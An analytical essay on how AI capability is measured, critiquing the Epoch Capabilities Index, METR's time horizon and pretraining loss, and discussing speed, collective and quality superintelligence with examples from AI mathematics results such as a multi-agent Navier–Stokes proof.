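The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for AI models that Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

- The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right.
- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability of a model that would score 50 percent on it.
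- α is the benchmark's slope. The higher it is, the more sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link the tests. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and used a single number for simplicity.

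Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and three models score 27, 50 and 88 percent. The logistic curve reaches those scores at −1, 0 and 2. The best model is therefore 3 units above the worst, and the gap between the top two is twice the gap between the bottom two.

Those distances come from the curve, since the data contain only three percentages. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the two gaps would be 38 and 23 points, a ratio of about 1.7. The choice of curve matters more for scores near 0 or 100 percent. On the logistic curve, going from 89 to 99 percent is about six times as big an improvement as going from 50 to 60 percent, while on a straight line the two are equal. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores about as well when Ho and colleagues tried it.

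The index also has no true zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, and on that scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI has since changed the scale, and GPT-5 now scores 150, but that doesn't mean it is 50 percent more intelligent than a model that scores 100.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the overall picture barely changes even if you replace the ECI with each model's rank. He is more worried that the method assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without this assumption, the data can only rank the models.

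The assumption matters because people write new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart. If newer tests separate similar models more sharply, a small improvement can produce a big jump in scores. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but that correction is reliable only if the shared curve is right. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

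This could affect one of the index's main findings. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around 2024 on the ECI, on a mathematics index and on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. A fourth measure, from the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of benchmarks that test reasoning, so Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration came from the change in tests. He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive and that a real acceleration would fit it too. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the WeirdML result, that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

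People already draw large conclusions from such slopes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic got the boost from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Both treat a point on the index as the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

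### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human programmer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

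This seems to solve the problem, because time is a ratio scale, so two hours is twice as long as one. But Lewis argues that the graphs of the horizon and the ECI show essentially the same picture, even though, on an ordinary vertical axis, the horizon curves steeply upward while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line.

METR assumes that

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a human needs. This is the ECI equation with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. Adding a fixed amount to log *h* multiplies *h* by a fixed factor, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other.

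Ho and colleagues found that the two measures match well. Their formula converts capability *C* to a horizon of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes and explains 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Capability in the leading models was rising by about 0.55 units a year, which by this formula makes the horizon 7.6 times as long each year.

| Model | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, as reported by Lee |
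|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 3 hours |

Whether GPT-4 to o1 was a bigger advance than o1 to GPT-5 depends on the measure. In units of capability, the first step was nearly twice as big (0.68 against 0.37), but in minutes, the second was almost four times as big (140 against 36). Both measures rank the three models in the same order.

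The exponential growth may also have more to do with people than with AI. Lewis suggests that the time someone needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child learning the times tables might take several times as long as an adult to do a multiplication, while an adult might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. If so, steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. Task lengths also depend on who is being timed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers at the same tasks from METR's code.

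Lewis then asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is more than the 293 that Opus 4.5 had reached, so a single version update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

These figures are very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and if METR requires 80 percent success instead of 50, the update is only about 40 percent as large as everything before it. But any exponential curve eventually gives results like this. A defender of the measure could accept these results and say that our intuitions about ability are logarithmic, like our sense of loudness. Lewis replies that METR's measure was supposed to be the intuitive one. He is right that the horizon doesn't establish exponential growth in intelligence, but his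 example can't establish linear growth either.

The horizon might also share the ECI's problem with changing tests. METR combined very short software tasks with longer ones that require many steps, and longer tasks magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time, but at 95 percent per step it will succeed about 36 percent of the time. Lewis notes that the horizon began to rise faster around the time models had mastered the short tasks, so the faster rise may not be independent evidence of the acceleration on the ECI.

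### Pretraining loss

AI companies also track pretraining loss, which can be measured without benchmark questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A language model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The average loss over many tokens is called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

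In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to development.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly thinks that two years of delayed progress in pretraining arrived at once.

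This measure avoids one weakness of the ECI because it uses the same text for every model. It is good evidence that OpenAI's models are getting better at predicting code much faster than before, but it isn't evidence that their intelligence is increasing seven times as fast.

One reason is that ability doesn't improve in proportion to prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent. Nobody could tell from those two numbers that the better model would solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

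Another problem is that no one knows the lowest possible loss. It must be above zero because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can predict every token with certainty. If the minimum is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removed only a quarter. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

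The most serious problem is that pretraining loss leaves out later training. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

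| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but scores well below o3. So loss can't reliably rank finished systems, let alone measure how much smarter one is than another.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates what share of progress doesn't show up in loss. Among 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed log-perplexity rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the rate at which the best such models improved. The type of text he used made little difference, which slightly weakens the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing focus on code. The share could differ for the leading companies' models.

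### What works without equal steps

Lewis doubts that better statistics would fix these measures. If researchers chose only benchmarks with the same slope, they could build a true interval scale, on which each unit changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor. But the scale would measure skill at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to, say, skill at mathematics. If researchers instead let every benchmark have its own curve, they could use more kinds of evidence but could only rank systems.

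Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different scales, and scientists arrived at a real scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis hopes that AI researchers might do the same, but he notes that the early thermometers roughly agreed, whereas the ECI and the time horizon have completely different shapes. There may also be no single quantity to measure.

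His argument is convincing about the measures that exist now, and it applies equally to people who say that AI is hitting a wall. The best reply is that many useful claims don't need an interval scale. Rankings stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the order, and so do forecasts of when AI will be able to do a particular task. For example, if a trend reaches a one-week horizon in a certain month, measuring the horizon on a logarithmic scale doesn't change the month.

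Forecasters still have to decide whether to extend a straight line through time horizons or through their logarithms, but they can test that choice against later models. Lee's figures give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025. Extending a straight line through the horizons predicts about 3.6 hours for February 2026, while using their logarithms predicts about 6.6 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes only the second prediction. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the test shows how forecasters can choose a scale without deciding whether it measures intelligence.

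The forecast still applies only to tasks like those in the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

Money can provide a ratio scale for a specific job. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors to the contest spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. For six AI models, the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. People can compare and multiply these amounts, but they describe a single contest.

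Lewis also favours concrete evidence. To judge whether AI seriously threatens computer security, he would look at incidents and insurance premiums, not a general capability score. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence makes "greatly exceeds" similarly concrete. A system qualifies if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and judging that requires no unit of intelligence.

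## Is a faster, larger or more numerous mind a smarter one?

A system could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence by thinking much faster than the experts it has to beat, by running as many copies of itself as there are experts, or by having better ideas. Only having better ideas sounds like greater intelligence in the everyday sense. But speed and numbers can produce results that no person could match, and it is hard to separate their contribution from that of better ideas.

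### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives each of these routes a name:

- Speed superintelligence is a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system.
- Quality superintelligence is a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

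His example of speed is a copy of a human brain running on a computer at 10,000 times the normal rate. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Companies and scientific communities are already collectives in his sense, but a collective superintelligence would have to outdo them by a wide margin. He describes a quality superintelligence as at least as far above human intelligence as ours is above a chimpanzee's or a dolphin's.

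Bostrom expects the three forms to suit different problems. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers help with work that divides into parts or needs many kinds of expertise. He thinks quality is, in what he admits is a vague sense, the most capable form, because it could solve problems that the other two could not, in practice, solve directly. But he also thinks each form could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is equal. For example, a fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one.

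This claim is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom accepts that humanity has the same indirect reach if it can build any superintelligence, so minds with equal indirect reach can differ hugely in ability. The claim also assumes that the fast mind will find a better design.

### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over brains, all of which grow as computers improve.

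| Advantage | What it buys | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Acting on the world also requires suitable sensors and machinery |
| Processing speed | More steps of reasoning per hour, or more lines of reasoning at once | Returns may diminish |
| Working memory and memorization | A system can keep far more material available than a person can | Having a fact available doesn't guarantee noticing that it matters |
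| Moving between computers | A system can switch to faster or more efficient hardware, perhaps while running | The same program gives the same answers, only sooner |
| Exact copying | Backups, and as many trained workers as the hardware can run | Copies share the original's blind spots |
| Shared learning | What one copy experiences can train all of them | Watching isn't always enough to learn how to act |

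Shared learning has a less obvious limit, which is that a model can draw the wrong lesson from another's experience. Suppose an expert who always knows which of two doors hides a prize opens the right one a thousand times, and a model learns from the recordings. Because the chosen door has the prize behind it in every recording, the model may conclude that choosing a door is evidence that the prize is there, and pick at random with complete confidence. To correct this mistake, it has to open some doors itself. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can pool raw learning signals, such as averaged adjustments to their parameters, only if the copies are all very similar.

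Fast input may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to compress, and good compression requires abstractions that a machine able to send everything may never need. Language models seem to have picked up many human abstractions from human text, which counts against a strong version of this argument, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

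### Which problems can be split up

The second row of the table combines speed and number, two advantages that people often confuse. Doubling a computer's speed halves the time any calculation takes, but adding a second computer does so only if the two can divide the work.

Some work can be divided almost perfectly among many agents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website launched in November 2026 where volunteers' AI agents each pick an open problem from a list. Within days, the site reported 2,616 solutions. Many were minor facts about number sequences, and some answered wrongly stated questions. But no agent had to wait for another, so twice as many agents should solve about twice as many problems until the easy ones run out.

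More minds also help in the search for a single answer. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. If one in a million succeeds, 10,000 attempts have about a 1 percent chance of including a success, and if the chance is zero, extra attempts add nothing. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent.

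Other work barely divides at all. Ten people can get through a detective novel in a tenth of the time by reading thirty pages each, but none of them will then know who did it. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general limit in 1967. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in order, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

With *p* at 90 percent, even infinitely many workers finish only ten times as fast as one.

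### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down and reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can, produced by an unreleased internal system. The proof constructs a vortex that tightens and speeds up without limit under a smooth outside force, while its total energy stays finite. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at the same time, with several teams trying different strategies.

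Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figure of 88 hours from the first launch to the solution. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running for a single agent. This is an upper bound, because some agents may have started later than others.

The agents' 880,000 hours of work can be converted into human work by time or by word count, but neither conversion is right. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or 148,000 per agent-hour. That is roughly 110,000 words an hour, while a person talking without a pause gets through about 9,000, so by word count the run comes to more than 5,000 years of human work. But people do much of their thinking without words, and an unknown share of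 the agents' text was repetition or dead ends. A mathematician also gets better at a problem over months of work on it, whereas without retraining, an agent can carry forward only what fits in its context or its notes.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes. They apparently did most of their work alone, so much of it must have been divisible. Amdahl's formula shows how much the speedup depends on the exact share of the work that can be divided. The table gives the time a single agent would have needed for a job that took 10,000 agents 88 hours.

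| Share of the job that splits | Time for one agent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 years |
| 99.9% | 9 years |
| 99% | 1 year |
| 90% | 5 weeks |

The run therefore did a century of thinking in 88 hours only if no agent had to wait for another's result. If 1 percent of the job had to be done one step at a time, the agents saved about a year compared with a single agent working alone.

They also had earlier work to build on. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That took around 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the later effort. OpenAI began the larger run after hearing rumours that others had solved a major problem. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician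 at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related questions for almost a year with a lot of help from AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster has questioned whether their sessions with those tools helped OpenAI. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had improved its models.

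### What groups add

Research on human groups gives little reason to expect that people's intelligence adds up when they work together. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues gave 699 people a variety of tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained about 43 percent of the variance in scores. The average intelligence of a group's members was only weakly related to this factor (a correlation of 0.15). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns fairly equally.

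Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this finding in 2017. In their experiments, the members' IQs explained around 80 percent of the differences between groups. Their studies were smaller, but the two sets of results differ so much that neither supports a firm conclusion. Both come from small groups of strangers doing short tasks.

A large group can do worse than one person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The vote could pick the most popular move, but it couldn't combine 50,000 shallow analyses into one deep one. Collaboration worked better in 2009, when the British mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help him find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. In 37 days, 27 people largely solved the problem through about 800 substantive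 comments. They could build on each other's partial ideas, which voters in a chess game can't easily do.

AI agents show a similar pattern. In late 2025, researchers led by Yubin Kim at Google and MIT found that a team of agents with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Repeating an attempt can also help a great deal. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model solved 16 percent of a set of software problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. Software has tests that identify the right answer, but on problems with no such check, someone still has to find the good attempt among the 250.

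More thinking time helps too, but with diminishing returns. The accuracy of OpenAI's first reasoning model, introduced in 2024, on competition mathematics rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for thinking. Each equal gain therefore required several times as much thinking as the one before.

OpenAI's results from October 2026 suggest that the quality of the individual agent matters more than the number of agents or how long they run. The company published progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and said that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of the results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates an average of about three hours of computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20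 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which the model made progress were only about 9 percent. How much further attempts would add depends on why the model failed on the others. If every problem had the same 9 percent chance on every attempt, ten attempts at each would bring the total to about 62 percent. If instead the model was certain to solve those 372 and unable to solve the rest, ten attempts would add nothing. The actual total would presumably be in between. At least one result, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, needed more than the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the model spent far more than three hours on it.

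### Better equipment or better intelligence

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" say that more memory, greater speed and many copies are just better equipment. A person with a calculator does sums faster, but nobody thinks it has made her more intelligent. On this view, a system with these advantages does the same kind of thinking as people do, with more resources.

Mind and equipment are much harder to tell apart in a program than in a person, whose equipment is outside the skull. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human abilities includes working memory and processing speed, and IQ tests measure both. If a woman could suddenly hold fifty digits in mind instead of seven, her score would rise, and most psychologists would say that one of her mental abilities had improved, so it would be odd to call the same change in a machine merely an equipment upgrade.

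The critics are right that speed and good judgement are different, and better judgement can help more than a millionfold increase in speed. Suppose a problem offers ten options at each step, and a system can examine a million sequences of steps. It can look 6 steps ahead, because 10⁶ is a million. If it becomes a million times faster, it can look 12 steps ahead. If it instead keeps its original speed but recognizes that only two of the ten options are ever worth considering, it can look almost 20 steps ahead, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

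This gives "quality" a usable meaning. One system thinks better than another about a problem if it can solve it in fewer steps with the same memory. This is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but it counts steps of thought instead of experience. By this measure, recent progress can't all have come from better equipment. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. It is very hard to believe that 10,000 copies of one of those systems would have solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, or even in 88 years.

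Another version of the objection holds that there are only so many basic ways to deal with a problem and people already have them all, so a machine can only use them faster. That doesn't follow, because a machine might also combine them better. Every computer program consists of a handful of basic operations, and the list has been complete for decades, yet programmers have kept finding far better programs by combining those operations in new ways.

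### Never, or not in time

A difference in quality could mean that the better mind has ideas a slower one could never reach, or only that the slower one wouldn't reach them in time.

The physicist David Deutsch, like Hassabis in his reply to LeCun, treats people as universal computers. He concludes that we can understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could exceed us only in speed and memory, both of which we could increase in ourselves.

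The formal part of this is correct, since a person with enough paper could carry out by hand every calculation in the Navier–Stokes run. If each token takes a trillion steps of arithmetic and she does one step a second, the first token would take about 32,000 years, and all 130 billion would take around 300,000 times the age of the universe. She would then have the proof, but she might not understand any of it.

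A simpler method can also find a proof of any provable statement eventually, by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. Any searcher using this method, however stupid, can fail to find an existing proof only by running out of time. But with 30 symbols there are about 10^1477 strings of just 1,000 characters, far too many to check in practice. The argument from universal computation therefore shows that people could reach any provable theorem in principle, but it puts no limit on how much better than us a machine could be in practice. It also leaves open whether people could *understand* everything, which is a stronger claim than being able to run any program.

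Comparing humans with apes makes it more plausible that some ideas are permanently out of a mind's reach. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. It almost certainly wouldn't, and a chimpanzee's wouldn't produce calculus. Yet a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and is built from much the same parts. A fairly modest change in the brain seems to have made whole subjects understandable, and Bostrom's analogy assumes that a further change could do the same.

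Deutsch replies that people crossed a threshold that apes did not. We can state a problem in words, write down partial results and teach them to someone else, and there may be no second threshold of this kind. This reply is reasonable, so the comparison with apes can't establish that machines will have thoughts we can't follow. But the reply doesn't establish that we will be able to follow all their thoughts either, because a person can write down each step of an argument without seeing why it works.

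### What kinds of mathematics AI has produced

Open problems in mathematics would be a good place to look for signs that AI systems already have ideas beyond human reach. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted those that anyone had solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

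The available counts don't support the idea that AI does this by brute speed alone. Finding a counterexample, a single case that breaks a general claim, can be a matter of trying enough candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case, so brute speed would probably produce a high share of counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October results, 78 of 372. The share is only a rough guide to how much was brute search, because many counterexamples require sophisticated constructions.

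Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had already pointed out in August that language models could prove difficult statements as well as refute them. He also argued that they were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, models that fast would have produced far more results. Those results came in October, so by his reasoning the models had by then made up much of what they lacked in August.

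Most of the evidence about individual results suggests that people would have got there later:

- Navier–Stokes was close to falling anyway. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer, who said everyone agreed that it would be the next of the Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.
- In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a conjecture from 1946 about distances between points. One week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.
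- The October step towards the Riemann hypothesis proves a new technical tool, but its own account of its contribution is that it makes two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full hypothesis.
- Alpöge describes the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself as a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the direction and Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

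Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup, takes the opposite view of another proof, in which Claude settled VP versus VNP, a question about the limits of computation open since 1979. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he says the mathematical tools Claude chose would never have occurred to a human mathematician. He may be right that nobody was about to try them, but "never" is hard to justify. Experts said similar things about AlphaGo's strangest moves, which human players then studied and began to use.

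People are taking longer to understand machine proofs than machines take to produce them. NPR reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have so far learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results once they understood them. Neither treats the ideas as permanently beyond human understanding. But if machines keep producing proofs faster than people can absorb them, the amount of mathematics that nobody understands will keep growing.

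These results also come from Djbinder's list of problems that people mention in papers. People had already thought of every question on the list, so it could hardly contain anything incomprehensible. An idea that no human could have would be more likely to show up in the questions a system asks. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who wrote in October that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures.

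## Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but has poor judgement about which theorems matter could still transform mathematics, because people can supply the questions. The same system might waste years on unimportant problems if it ran a laboratory. Whether a strength makes up for a weakness depends on how the task combines the two abilities, and on whether the system can find a way to do the task without the weaker one.

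### Adding and multiplying

A compensatory model adds abilities together, so enough of one can offset a lack of another. Exams often work this way. A student who gets 99 percent on algebra and 20 percent on geometry averages about 60 percent, which may well be enough to pass.

In a non-compensatory model, a task needs every ability at once, and the chances of success multiply. Suppose a system designs an experiment correctly 99 percent of the time but interprets the results correctly only 20 percent of the time. Its average success rate is about 60 percent, but it gets both steps right only about 20 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198). Multiplying assumes that the two steps are independent, but even if they aren't, the chance of getting both right in this example is between 19 and 20 percent.

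Which ability is most worth improving also depends on which model is right. If the chances multiply, making the system's experimental design perfect adds only 0.2 percentage points to its success rate, while raising its interpretation from 20 to 30 percent adds almost 10. If abilities add up, a one-point gain has the same effect in any of them.

Some tasks offer two independent routes to the same result, and then the stronger ability decides.

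| What the task needs | Result with 0.99 and 0.2 | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A good total | 0.6 | Work whose parts are useful separately, such as a quiz or a collection of short translations |
| Both abilities | 0.2 | Chains that one failure ruins, such as landing an aircraft or writing a proof |
| Either ability | 0.99 | Problems with two routes, such as an equation you can solve with algebra or by drawing a graph |

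Most real work combines tasks where every step must go right with tasks where a few successes are enough. In a research programme, for example, each experiment needs every step to be sound, but the programme can survive many failed experiments if a few succeed.

The stricter averages that Fourati applied to GPT-5 belong to one family, which covers the range between adding abilities up and counting only the weakest. For *n* scores, the formula is

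*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and scores of 0.99 and 0.2 give 0.6. With *p* = −1, they give 0.33, and as *p* falls further, the result approaches 0.2. Fourati wants gaps to count against a system because human abilities depend on each other. For example, poor working memory limits how well someone can reason. But he considers *p* = −1 too harsh on its own, since a system that has made real but uneven progress can still score close to zero. No single value of *p* can be right for every task, because whether a gap matters depends on the task.

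Benchmark data don't settle the question either. The study that placed people and AI models on four axes also included an analysis that multiplied the abilities, but it never converged on an answer.

The same work can look very different under the two models. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to resemble real office projects, gives AI models thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files, then checks the finished work against a list of criteria. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. This result is unsurprising if probabilities multiply, since a model that independently met each of 20 criteria 84 percent of the time would meet all 20 about 3 percent of the time.

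### Ways around a weak ability

Even when a task seems to need an ability, a system can sometimes do it another way.

Memory can replace reasoning if the problem has come up before. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes recognizes shingles without working through the possibilities, and a language model that has read most published chemistry can answer many exam questions in much the same way. But the amount to remember grows quickly as problems vary in more ways. If cases differ in 30 yes-or-no features and every combination needs its own answer, someone would have to remember more than a billion answers unless they understood the rule that produces them.

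Search can replace insight if there are few enough options. You can open a three-digit combination lock without knowing anything about locks by trying all 1,000 codes, which takes about 17 minutes at one code a second. At the same rate, trying every code on a ten-digit lock would take more than 300 years.

Tools and written notes can replace working memory. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, suggests that AI models benefit too. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent under standard conditions and 100 percent with an adapter, a piece of software that sits between the model and the puzzles. The cost of the test also fell, from $24,200 to $4,100. The software company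 MindStudio's analysis of an earlier Astra model suggests that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained even more, going from 54.9 to 98.2 percent. The gap between the two models shrank from about 15 points to 2, although scores near 100 percent leave little room for a gap. Much of the original gap may have come from how well the models coped without notes rather than how well they solved puzzles.

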